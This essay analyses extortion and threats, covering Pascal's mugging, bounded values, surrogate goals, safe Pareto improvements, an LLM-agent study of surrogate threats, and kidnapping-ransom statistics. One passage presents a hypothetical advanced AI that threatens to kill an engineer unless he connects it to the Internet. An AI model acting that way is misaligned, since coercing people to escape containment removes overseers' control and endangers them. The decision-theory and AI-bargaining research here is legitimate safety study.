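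The number of people who share a concern matters too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a button that destroys 1,000 dollars belonging to each of ten people instead of 10,000 belonging to Bob. If they don't act together, Alice can extort them one at a time, and Baumann suggests that ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until they pay, may work like this. If they all retaliate when she threatens one of them, she can collect less from each but has just as much to lose. She could threaten all ten together, but each would then be tempted to let the others pay. If the extortionist shares the concern, carrying out the threat would hurt him too. Fred's concern for simulated people leaves him exposed on both counts, since he has few allies and the aliens evidently don't share it.

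### Threats that cost nothing

One reader of Freeman's story thought the main problem was that the extortionist's trade has no downside for him. He offers not to torture anyone, and torturing people was probably never worth anything to him. When he loses nothing by carrying out a threat, r1 and t have no finite value, any payment is a profit, and nothing deters him from making the threat.

But the extortionist gains nothing by carrying out the threat either. Once Fred has refused, an extortionist who would be slightly worse off for carrying it out would prefer to drop the matter, and one who would be no worse off is indifferent. Fred therefore needs some reason to believe that the extortionist will go ahead.

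The extortionist might carry out his threat because other targets are watching or because he is spiteful. If he loses nothing by doing so, even a slight motive is enough, but a slight motive against it is also enough to stop him. He might want to trade with humans later, or keep his hostages for another attempt. A computer that is torturing a trillion people can't do anything else at the same time, so an extortionist can rarely carry out a threat without giving something up. Threats that require no sacrifice are the easiest to make credible, but they aren't automatically credible.

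Baumann leaves open how credibility fits into his ratios. As before, a target facing a single threat is better off paying only if the chance that the extortionist follows through is more than *d*/*h*, the demand divided by the harm.

If a threat takes no effort or resources to make, people who are bluffing can make it too. Suppose a thousand people send Fred the same threat and only one of them means it. If the harm is 100 and the demand is 10, the average loss from refusing is 0.1, which is less than the demand, so he should ignore them. An extortionist who means it has to stand out from the others, and one way is to partly carry out the threat. This may be why the aliens have already started torturing people and sent the videos.

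Partial execution isn't always possible. In another of Baumann's examples, an advanced AI demands that an engineer connect it to the Internet and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world by other means. The AI has a lot to gain and little to lose. But by the time it could carry out the threat, it would no longer have any reason to, and it can't carry out part of it beforehand.

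This defence is weak because *d*/*h* can be very small. At the original exchange rate of one torture to one death, Fred should surrender if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the aliens will follow through. With a thousand times as many copies, a chance above one in 100,000 would be enough. An extortionist who can make the threatened harm as large as he likes therefore needs almost no credibility.

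### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

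The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number of people he threatens can grow much faster than his story becomes less probable. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its initial probability for every extra bit in the program. It doesn't lower the probability for how long the program would run or how many people it would simulate. A huge number can also be written briefly, as "10^310" is, so a larger threat need not make the program much longer. Suppose the stranger's story, including a threat to kill 10^310 people, takes 1,000 bits to write down. Its probability is then about 1 in 10^301, and the expected number of deaths is about a billion.

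This is the clearest case of a preference that is easy to thwart. The mugger needs only a sentence, whereas Alice needed a button and the aliens needed spheres. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasoned like this, since a philosopher could take control of its decisions as a joke. A commenter under the post objected that anyone who took such threats seriously could be controlled by anybody who named a large enough number, and that once this became known "the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes". Another commenter thought the number stops being informative when it is too large to check. A mugger who really could kill that many people would do better to exaggerate and ask for ten dollars.

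*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he promises Pascal a magical reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, so there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for him, and that 2,000 happy days are worth twice as much as 1,000. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected reward is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

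Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal a trade and doesn't threaten him, so Pascal's loss isn't due to extortion. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* concludes that the offer and the threat need different solutions. It holds that committing to ignore blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides removes the problem with threats, but doesn't protect against Bostrom's mugger, who offers such a trade. The paper is right about the offer, but its solution to threats is incomplete. Someone with unbounded values also has to apply them when choosing a policy. If there is any chance that a mugger will threaten a known refuser and follow through, he can name a harm large enough to make refusing look like the worse policy.

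Peter Baumann (2009), not the Baumann of the three ratios, replied to Bostrom that the mugger wins because he names the reward after Pascal names a probability. If Pascal says 1 in *n*, the mugger offers a reward larger than *n*. This suggests that Pascal should hear the reward before giving a probability, and should give lower probabilities to larger rewards.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue by having Pascal assign lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives a promise of *x* days of bliss a probability of 1 in 10^6 × (*x* + 1,000), so the expected reward is less than a millionth of a day, however large the promise. The mugger then brings in a boss, who says that 2^*x* others are silently making the same promise, and the expected value becomes infinite again. Pascal can escape by using a probability that falls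 exponentially as the promise grows, but he admits that he chooses it only because it lets him keep his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan defend a solution that appeals to the many possible muggers. Perhaps someone else in the alley will give Pascal the same enormous reward for refusing. He has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger's trick is to draw attention to only one of them. Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's claims needn't make his powers any more believable, because someone with such powers would have little reason to want a wallet.

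Yudkowsky had already doubted that the possibilities would cancel exactly, and with stakes this large, a tiny imbalance is enough to decide the matter. One of his commenters gave a reason to expect an imbalance, which is that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan's reply is still persuasive against a stranger who offers only words, but it doesn't help Fred. He has videos, engineering diagrams and a sphere in his pocket, but no comparable evidence for aliens who will torture a trillion people if he surrenders.

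### Putting a limit on the loss

The mugger can enlarge his threat by words alone only if the target's disvalue grows without limit. Suppose instead that it can't exceed *B*, however many victims there are. If complying has disvalue *D*, the further loss from refusing can't exceed *B* − *D*, so r2 can't fall below *D*/(*B* − *D*). The target should refuse whenever the chance that the threat will be carried out is less than *D*/*B*. If *B* is no larger than *D*, no threat can make complying worthwhile.

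Suppose Fred thinks that nothing that happens to simulated people could be worse than 50 billion deaths. Meeting the demand would mean ten billion deaths, so r2 is at least 1/4, and he should refuse unless the chance that the aliens will follow through is more than one in five. If his limit is 15 billion deaths, r2 is at least 2 and the chance has to be more than two in three. With either limit, threatening a quadrillion copies would be no more effective than threatening a trillion.

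A participant in the discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected that limits are arbitrary and that Pascal's mugging still works if the limit is wide enough. This is partly right. If Fred can't mind any outcome more than he would mind losing a billion dollars, a mugger who wants five dollars only has to convince him that there is one chance in 200 million that the threat is sincere. But the mugger can't lower the chance he needs by naming a larger number, so he has to provide evidence, as an ordinary extortionist does.

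A limit also doesn't stop the extortionist from coming back, because paying doesn't use up any of *B*, and the next threat can be just as large.

The main drawback of a limit is that it changes what Fred cares about. Once the suffering reaches his limit, he is as indifferent to a further trillion victims as Thud is to the first. *against difference making risk aversion* points out that with bounded values, what someone should do can depend on things they can't predictably change. If Fred came to believe that distant galaxies already contained nearly enough suffering to reach his limit, he would hardly be moved by a threat to torture a trillion more people or by a chance to rescue them.

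A bookmaker could exploit agents with unbounded values without making a mugger's threats. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that, on reasonable assumptions about what they believe, agents with unbounded utilities are open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

The extortion argument applies better to concern that grows with each added victim than to concern for distant outcomes. A parent's love for one child can be very strong, but a kidnapper can threaten only the harm to that child. Fred's concern for simulated people is riskier because anyone with enough computers can make more of them, and each one adds as much to his loss as the last. He could reduce the risk by giving additional victims less weight while still caring about them. He could also adopt a surrogate goal, an added and harmless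 concern meant to draw threats away from what he really values. This would leave the price of a threat unchanged but change what the extortionist destroys by carrying it out.

### Doctor Evil's ransom

A commenter on LessWrong argued that values which aren't proportional to numbers are exploitable too. Suppose there are a trillion happy people, so many that a few more or less hardly matter to you. Doctor Evil takes five hostages and demands that you kill six of the trillion. Losing six of the trillion seems less important than saving five individuals, so you agree. He then returns with five more hostages and makes the same demand.

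The argument depends on valuing the hostages separately from everyone else. If you refuse, a trillion people are left. If you give in, a trillion minus six plus five are left, which is one fewer. Anyone who always prefers more happy people to fewer will refuse, even if the difference matters very little to them. Another commenter generalized this to a case where Doctor Evil holds *B* hostages and demands *C* deaths. The choice is then between losing *B* people and losing *C*, so someone who always places more value on a larger population should give in only when *B* is larger than *C*, whether or not that value rises in proportion to the number of people.

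The victim in the commenter's example mistakenly counts the five as precious while they are hostages and as a negligible part of the population once they are free. As a result, he can lose one person every time Doctor Evil visits. This is a real weakness, but it comes from changing how he counts, and he could have it whatever the shape of his values.

A ransom in money is different, because the target has to know how much the hostages matter, not just which number is larger. Suppose someone values a population at the square root of its size. If there are 100 other people, saving five hostages adds about 0.25 to the total. If there are a trillion others, it adds about 0.0000025. Doctor Evil could therefore demand about 100,000 times as much from a target who thought only 100 other people existed, so he would have a reason to make her think so. The square root also has no upper limit, so it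 wouldn't protect her from Pascal's mugger, who could double his threat by naming four times as many victims.

Real people may be closer to Doctor Evil's victim than to either of these consistent agents. Several participants in the same discussion admitted that a detailed story about one victim moved them more than the knowledge that strangers were being murdered at that moment. An extortionist who knew this would send Fred a video of one copy instead of threatening a trillion.

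## Whether giving up the concern would bring safety

A limit on Fred's concern would protect him only against very large threats. Michael, the analyst in Freeman's story, offers him a procedure that could completely remove his concern for simulated people. But extortionists choose their targets based on what they believe about them, and the procedure would change Fred without changing those beliefs.

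### The suspicion threshold

One reader of the story objected that a change of values wouldn't prevent the extortion attempt. The aliens would still see a small chance that Fred hadn't really changed, and they would lose nothing by trying.

Suppose an extortionist can demand 1,000 and each attempt costs him 10, whether or not it succeeds. He then breaks even with a 1 per cent chance of being paid, rather than the one in sixty in the comparison with Thud. If an attempt costs nothing, any chance of being paid gives him an expected profit.

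Fred would find it harder than Thud to convince an extortionist that he doesn't care, because Thud has been indifferent for a lifetime and Fred has a history of nightmares. Suppose the extortionist is 90 per cent sure that Fred would pay, and then hears that Fred has completed Michael's procedure. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, this news would have to be 891 times as likely if Fred would no longer pay as if he still would. But people who still care have a good reason to spread the same news about themselves. If one in ten of them would do so, along with everyone who had really changed, the news is only ten times as likely, and the chance that Fred would pay falls to 47 per cent.

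The threshold applies to the chance that Fred both cares and would pay. If the extortionist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Fred cares, but expects people who care to pay only one time in fifty, the combined chance is 1 per cent.

Ceasing to care, pretending to have ceased, and being believed have different effects:

| | The extortionist thinks Fred might well pay | The extortionist is sure Fred won't pay |
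|---|---|---|
| Fred still cares | He threatens Fred, who pays or risks the victims' suffering | He leaves Fred alone, and Fred can go on helping the victims |
| Fred has stopped caring | He threatens Fred, who refuses, and the victims may suffer | He leaves Fred alone, and Fred does nothing for the victims |

By Fred's present values, the best result is that he goes on caring while the extortionist is sure he won't pay. He could achieve this by successfully pretending not to care or by becoming known for refusing to pay. Actually ceasing to care helps only if it is easier to prove. It would be easier to prove among Parfit's transparent people, who can't deceive each other, but an ordinary extortionist can't directly observe whether Fred cares.

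Fred is also the wrong person to treat. He works in a cafeteria and can't surrender on Earth's behalf, so the aliens have no reason to consider his preferences. Michael's procedure might cure Fred's nightmares, but it would affect the threat only if the people who could surrender underwent it and the aliens knew.

### Fred's reasons by his present values

Another reader asked what Fred would be trying to achieve. If he wants his future preferences to come true, he should learn to prefer the universe exactly as it is, but if he wants his current preferences to come true, he probably shouldn't change them. Fred does tell Michael that he'd prefer the aliens not to have this power over him, but he also wants them to stop torturing people, and the procedure wouldn't help with that.

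Tobias Baumann argues in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that changing your goals is usually a bad idea by the standard of your original goals, because you will then work towards the wrong thing. An indifferent Fred, for example, wouldn't help if someone later found a way to hack into the spheres and free the people inside.

In the earlier example of a refusal policy, a known payer expected to lose 5 and a known refuser 1. If Fred stops caring and extortionists believe him, he will refuse the few threats that still arrive. By his current values, the expected loss is then 1 plus the good he would otherwise have done for the victims. If that good is worth less than 4 to him, dropping the concern is better than remaining a payer. If extortionists don't believe him and threaten him as often as before, the expected harm is 25, and he would have done better to keep paying.

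If Fred became known for refusing instead, he would have the same expected loss of 1 and could keep helping the victims. So by his present values, dropping the concern is better than refusing only if indifference is easier to maintain or prove. It may be easier for someone who knows he would give in as soon as he saw the video.

Giving up the concern could be worthwhile if Fred could do almost nothing for the victims, couldn't trust himself to refuse, and could convince extortionists that he had changed. The case for giving it up would be stronger if the extortionists created or endangered the victims only to put pressure on people like him. All of this could be true of people whom aliens simulate in spheres that nobody can reach. Fred's concern would then do those people more harm than good, and he would have a reason to give it up for their sake. He would have to do so before the threat,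 because once the aliens have a trillion prisoners, ceasing to care has the same effect on the prisoners as refusing.

### Adding a harmless concern

A surrogate goal adds a concern instead of removing one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in his 2017 post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

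Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but wants even more to stay alive, so an extortionist could threaten to kill her. She therefore makes herself care intensely that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If this works, the extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, because she now finds the sphere horrifying, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

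Caring about the sphere exposes her to extortion, just as caring about heaps of pebbles would. But this concern is useful to her because an extortionist can act against it without hurting anyone.

Baumann doubts that people can easily rewrite their values like this, so he and later writers mostly have in mind AI systems, which designers could give a surrogate goal from the start. He does mention a possible human case, in which strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might serve as surrogates for the success of a country or religion, but he calls this debatable and doubts that anyone planned it.

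A surrogate goal doesn't reduce what the target loses by giving in. In the earlier example, a known payer would still expect to lose 5. A known refuser who expected to lose 1 through executed threats would lose nothing by her original values, and the same is true of a refuser who received threats regardless and expected to lose 25. A surrogate goal therefore helps with the main drawback of refusal, which is that hostages suffer when deterrence fails. But if Fred would always have surrendered to stop the torture, he would now have to surrender to stop the spheres, and ten billion people would still die.

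### What a surrogate goal requires

The extortionist will switch to the new target only if it is at least as profitable as the old one. Suppose he demands 1,000 and would lose 50 by carrying out a refused threat against the woman's life. That threat is worth making if there is at least about a 5 per cent chance that she'll pay. If carrying out a threat against the sphere would cost him 80, he'll go on threatening her life. If it would cost him 5, he'll switch, but he'll then need only about a 0.5 per cent chance that she'll pay, so she can expect more threats.

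Matching the costs is difficult when only the extortionist knows them. Suppose attacking the sphere would cost every extortionist 50, while killing her would cost half of them 60 and the other half 40. The second half would still threaten her life. She could choose a surrogate that costs 35 to attack, which would attract both groups but make extortion cheaper for both. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes this as a trade-off between deflecting more threats and weakening one's bargaining position. If everyone knew the costs, she would only need a surrogate slightly less costly to attack than she is. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models the problem mathematically, and an extortionist's private costs in the model can include damage to his reputation and the reactions of third parties.

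He might also threaten both her life and the sphere to frighten her more. Baumann suggests making the surrogate open-ended, for example by having her mind larger spheres more, so that an extortionist who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere. That would keep threats away from her original goal, but if her horror has no upper limit, Pascal's mugger could exploit it.

The woman must respond to threats to create the sphere as she used to respond to threats against her life. By her original values she should never pay to prevent a sphere, but if extortionists expect her to refuse, they'll threaten her life again. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the right policy as "concession-equivalent", which means she is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against what she originally cared about. She doesn't need to feel horror at the sphere if she can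 follow this policy without it. Baumann adds that an updateless agent could follow the policy without changing its goals, because the policy looked best in advance.

If she gave in less often than before, extortionists might also punish her for adopting the surrogate goal by attacking her original one. Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats about as attractive to extortionists as they were. He thinks committing never to give in may still be valuable, but suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that any punishment is aimed at it instead of the original.

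She must still pursue her other goals as before. Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs so that she wouldn't spend her life trying to prevent platinum spheres. She could also object only to spheres that someone makes as a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to distinguish threats from offers of trade, and people often disagree about the baseline for telling them apart.

This makes the surrogate harder to believe in. People learn what others value mostly by watching what they do. An extortionist can see the woman lock her doors and go to the doctor, but he never sees her do anything about platinum. To convince him, she could spend money on preventing spheres, but that would take resources from her real goals. If he thinks the surrogate is a trick, he'll threaten her life, and she'll respond as she always did. She is then no worse off than before, whereas if Fred had stopped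 caring, he would let the victims suffer.

Yudkowsky objects that an agent with a surrogate goal will not want to keep it. Once the woman cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with a second surrogate, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it against her. She would be in the same position as Fred on Michael's couch. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new values. A commenter under his post thought an agent would look for ways around this requirement, such as changing how it responds to extortion. The commenter preferred a surrogate that sometimes occurs naturally and is easy to prevent, because the agent would then have a reason to keep caring about it even if nobody made threats.

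The problem becomes harder when several people share a concern. If the woman's relatives also want her to live and each adopts a different surrogate, a threat against her life still pressures the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate pressures only one person. An extortionist may therefore prefer to threaten her. Fred and others who care about simulated people would have to coordinate their surrogates to avoid this.

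### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turn the idea into a general theory of bargaining. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A country that arms itself can invade one that doesn't, so both will arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

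Each country could instead instruct its commission to leave the army at home and to treat conflicting demands as though they would still lead to war. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
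| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only outcome that changes for the countries is war, and both prefer what replaces it. If each commission would make a demand a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in sixteen under the old instructions, and the new ones would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often their commissions would clash, because the new instructions are at least as good for both in every row. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the improvement safe for this reason.

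They assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options wouldn't affect their other choices. They also assume that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. This second assumption is easier to accept about representatives who follow their instructions than about people who know that no war will follow.

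The paper also describes one-sided versions, in which only one party has to change its representative's instructions. These are more like a surrogate goal, because an extortionist need not agree to anything and finds the new target at least as attractive. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions real practices that somewhat resemble the idea: single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Plains warriors could win honour by touching an enemy.

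### Later results

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes parties who keep their original strategies but renegotiate if these would lead to a bad outcome. DiGiovanni reports that, under certain conditions, each party prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. For Fred, refusing would then never turn out worse than surrendering. But the result requires that each party can check how the other would have responded to different commitments, and doesn't expect opponents to punish it for taking part.

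Side payments create more opportunities. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider a version of Chicken in which a crash gives both drivers −9. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0, though he would never choose this on his own.

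The drivers bind themselves to act on the result of a mock game, then play it on paper. If the first driver dares and the second swerves on paper, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both swerve on paper, they get 4 each. If both dare on paper, they crash in the real game only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Every payoff is now halfway between its original value and 5, so the mock game has the same strategic structure as the original and no outcome is worse for either driver. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such payments make safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

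Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether agents built on language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. In their main example, a competitor tells a businessman's agent that she'll spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, she threatens to burn the 100 dollars instead.

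The team wrote 101 scenarios and compared four methods. One of the two most accurate has three steps. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. The translation doesn't show that the threat is harmless, so it gives the model no special reason to refuse. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about as well, and both did much better than describing the surrogate goal in the instructions. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the tests measured how agents respond to threats, not whether a real threatener would trust them to respond that way.

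A threatener may have good reason to refuse a harmless substitute for violence. One critic imagines bandits who attack a merchant's caravan. If they use real weapons, each side gets a payoff of 3 if the merchant gives in and −2 if there is a fight. If they agree to use the substitute, each side gets 4 if the merchant gives in, but if he resists, he keeps his goods and gets 9, and the bandits get −1. A merchant who knows the bandits have agreed to the substitute will therefore order his caravan to resist. If the bandits can foresee this, they will keep their real weapons, since 3 is better than −1.

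The merchant could avoid this by proving that he'll give in as often as he would have to real weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying what such a proof would require, and suggests that the order of decisions may matter. A target who adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how stubborn to be will care about losing the surrogate. If he decides first, knowing that the surrogate is coming, he has nothing to lose from the threats it will attract and can be much more stubborn.

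## What real hostage markets show

Governments have paid ransoms for their citizens, donors have bought slaves to free them, and carbon markets have paid factories to destroy a waste gas. In each case somebody paid for an outcome that somebody else controlled. These cases give some evidence on two questions that invented numbers can't settle: whether people known to care attract threats against what they care about, and whether refusing to pay deters those threats.

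### Whether ransoms lead to more kidnappings

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best statistical evidence that paying attracts kidnappers. It compares politically motivated kidnappings between 1978 and 2013 across three groups of countries. The first is the United States and the United Kingdom, which say publicly that they don't pay. The second is the European Union without the United Kingdom. The third, which overlaps with the second, is ten countries with a record of making concessions: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

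The table shows how often kidnappers won a concession when they held citizens of these countries. The figures come from *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), which reviews the study. Jenkins wrote it for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
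| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the monthly number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate and is used to infer from the data when that rate jumps. They estimated that kidnappers' past successes in winning concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978, the estimate was 26 to 57 per cent.

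The 87 per cent figure is easy to misread because sources describe it differently. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner 2016), a press release from the researchers' university, gives it as the difference between countries that negotiated and countries that didn't pay. Jenkins describes it as the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by mostly refusing. Americans were still the most frequent victims, with 84 taken since 2001. Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the number one target whatever their government did, but "No. 1 plus" if it gave in.

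Even at face value, the largest estimate implies that refusal prevents only about 47 per cent of the kidnappings a payer would suffer, well short of the four fifths it had to prevent in the earlier example. But the study didn't compare countries that always paid with countries that never did. Kidnappers got something in about one in ten cases involving citizens of the strictest governments, and in fewer than one in four involving citizens of the most generous. Refusal might deter more kidnappings if a country's government, families and companies all never paid.

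Sandler also estimated that each hostage a government gets back by giving in leads to approximately one more abduction. If the government keeps paying, the chain never ends. If each payment led to only half an abduction on average, the chain would total two abductions, including the first.

### Whether refusing protects a country's citizens

Jenkins has studied hostage-taking since 1972 and has also helped the families and employers of hostages. He finds little evidence that the American policy deters anyone. The policy dates from March 1973, when Black September terrorists seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and, a few hours later, killed both diplomats and a Belgian official.

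A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (despite missing data for 1993), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Any effect of the 1973 policy is hard to see in these numbers, and an average of about eight a year is too low to support firm conclusions. The database also lists 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans, so the two governments that refuse most firmly have the most kidnapped citizens.

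These totals don't account for how many people from each country the kidnappers could reach. Suppose 10,000 Americans and 1,000 Swiss work in a dangerous region, and kidnappers take 20 of the Americans and five of the Swiss. There are four times as many American hostages, but each Swiss worker runs two and a half times the risk. Jenkins acknowledges that the high American and British totals may partly reflect how many Americans and Britons are abroad.

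Two other studies found little sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* covers 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and attributes kidnapping mainly to general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, noted that France had seen no discernible increase in kidnappings, although the press often accused it of paying ransoms.

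Nationality did make a large difference to what happened after capture. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages but 12 per cent of other Westerners. According to New America, eight in ten hostages from the European Union came home from jihadist captivity, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Jenkins thinks the groups' hatred of the United States explains part of the gap. Death rates among British hostages also differed by captor. Jihadists killed 32 per cent of the Britons they held, and other kidnappers killed 6 per cent. Some of the other kidnappers wanted cash, and private parties paid it.

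Jenkins's older case studies from Latin America show that when one party refuses kidnappers' demands, the threat can move to another. Argentina's government took a hard line, so the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead of officials. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could raise more than a million dollars, an amount that took Uruguay's guerrillas, the Tupamaros, about 30 bank robberies to collect.

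In Brazil, where the government gave in, the number of prisoners freed for each hostage also rose: 15 for the American ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, both kidnapped in 1970. But the Tupamaros kept kidnapping people too, although Uruguay's government refused to release anyone. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible, often by brutal means that he doesn't endorse.

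### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

The studies partly address different questions. Jenkins looks for a fall in the number of Americans taken hostage and doesn't find one. Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more hostages kidnappers would have taken if governments had conceded more often. A policy of refusing concessions could prevent an increase without producing a fall, as Jenkins accepts. He also says, though he admits he is "on soft ground", that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it.

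The comparison between nationalities could also miss a real effect. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they find and learn the nationality later, a French ransom makes kidnapping more attractive and raises the risk for everyone in the region, not French people in particular. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility, which would help explain why one country's refusal to pay protects its own citizens so little.

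Brandt and colleagues' result has a different weakness. Al-Qaeda groups carried out many of the kidnappings after 2001 in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. If those groups' growth led to both more kidnappings and more European concessions, the concessions could appear to have caused some of the increase in kidnappings that the groups' growth caused. A changepoint model can find the month in which a rate jumped, but identifying the cause takes further assumptions.

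Neither side has good data on who paid. *Paying Terrorist Ransoms* (Davis and Wilner, 2022) compared what 20 countries said publicly with what they did privately and found significant differences. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. American policy has also never stopped families or employers from paying. The kidnappers in 118 of the 356 American cases are unknown. Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals after cash, who wouldn't care whether a government or a family paid.

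Together, the studies make it likely that paying ransoms attracts some further kidnappings and that one government's refusal to pay deters fairly few. This weakens the reply that the fault lies in giving in. Kidnappers who want publicity are a bigger problem for that reply. They can cause a political crisis or make a propaganda video whether or not anyone pays, but only if the public cares about the hostage. A country of Thuds would give them little publicity, so indifference might protect its citizens from these kidnappers where a refusal policy would not.

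A research overview by Good Authority, a political science website, gives some indirect support for this. It reports that hostage-takers are more likely to target democracies and that media coverage is an important reason. But stable democracies are also more likely to make concessions, so it is hard to tell whether public concern or the prospect of payment attracts the kidnappers.

### Recent kidnappings in the Sahel

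The Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, has become the main test of these ideas. Before 2025, the conflict monitor ACLED usually recorded between two and four abductions of foreigners a year in the central Sahel. The exception was 2022, when JNIM, a group affiliated with al-Qaeda, carried out 13. ACLED's *Is the Islamic State Sahel Province kidnapping more foreigners?* (2025) reports that a rival group, which had no confirmed case since 2018, took six foreigners between 1 January and 1 February 2025. BBC News' *Kidnapping of foreigners soars in Africa's lawless Sahel region* (2026) reports 30 separate incidents involving foreigners by the end of November.

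ACLED analyst Héni Nsaibia thinks the group needed money and chose foreigners because they bring higher ransoms than locals. Bandits may also have taken hostages because they knew they could sell them to the group. This is fairly direct evidence that a reputation for paying attracts kidnappers. But the group had also gained territory where it could hold captives, so its opportunities may have changed more than its motive.

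The United Arab Emirates reportedly paid a ransom of 50 million dollars for hostages in Mali, and allAfrica's *Sahel* dates the payment to 30 October. The payment may well encourage more abductions, but it can't explain those of the previous ten months.

Kidnappers in the Sahel don't depend on foreigners, even though foreigners are the most valuable hostages. Walther and Laskaris, in *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*, analysed nearly 58,000 violent events in 17 West African countries between January 2000 and June 2024. Most ransom victims were Westerners until the end of the 2010s. As fewer foreigners came to the region, armed groups turned to local civilians, and abductions and forced disappearances have increased twentyfold since JNIM formed in 2017. The increase has not been steady. ACLED counted 526 kidnappings of local people in 2021 and 222 in 2024.

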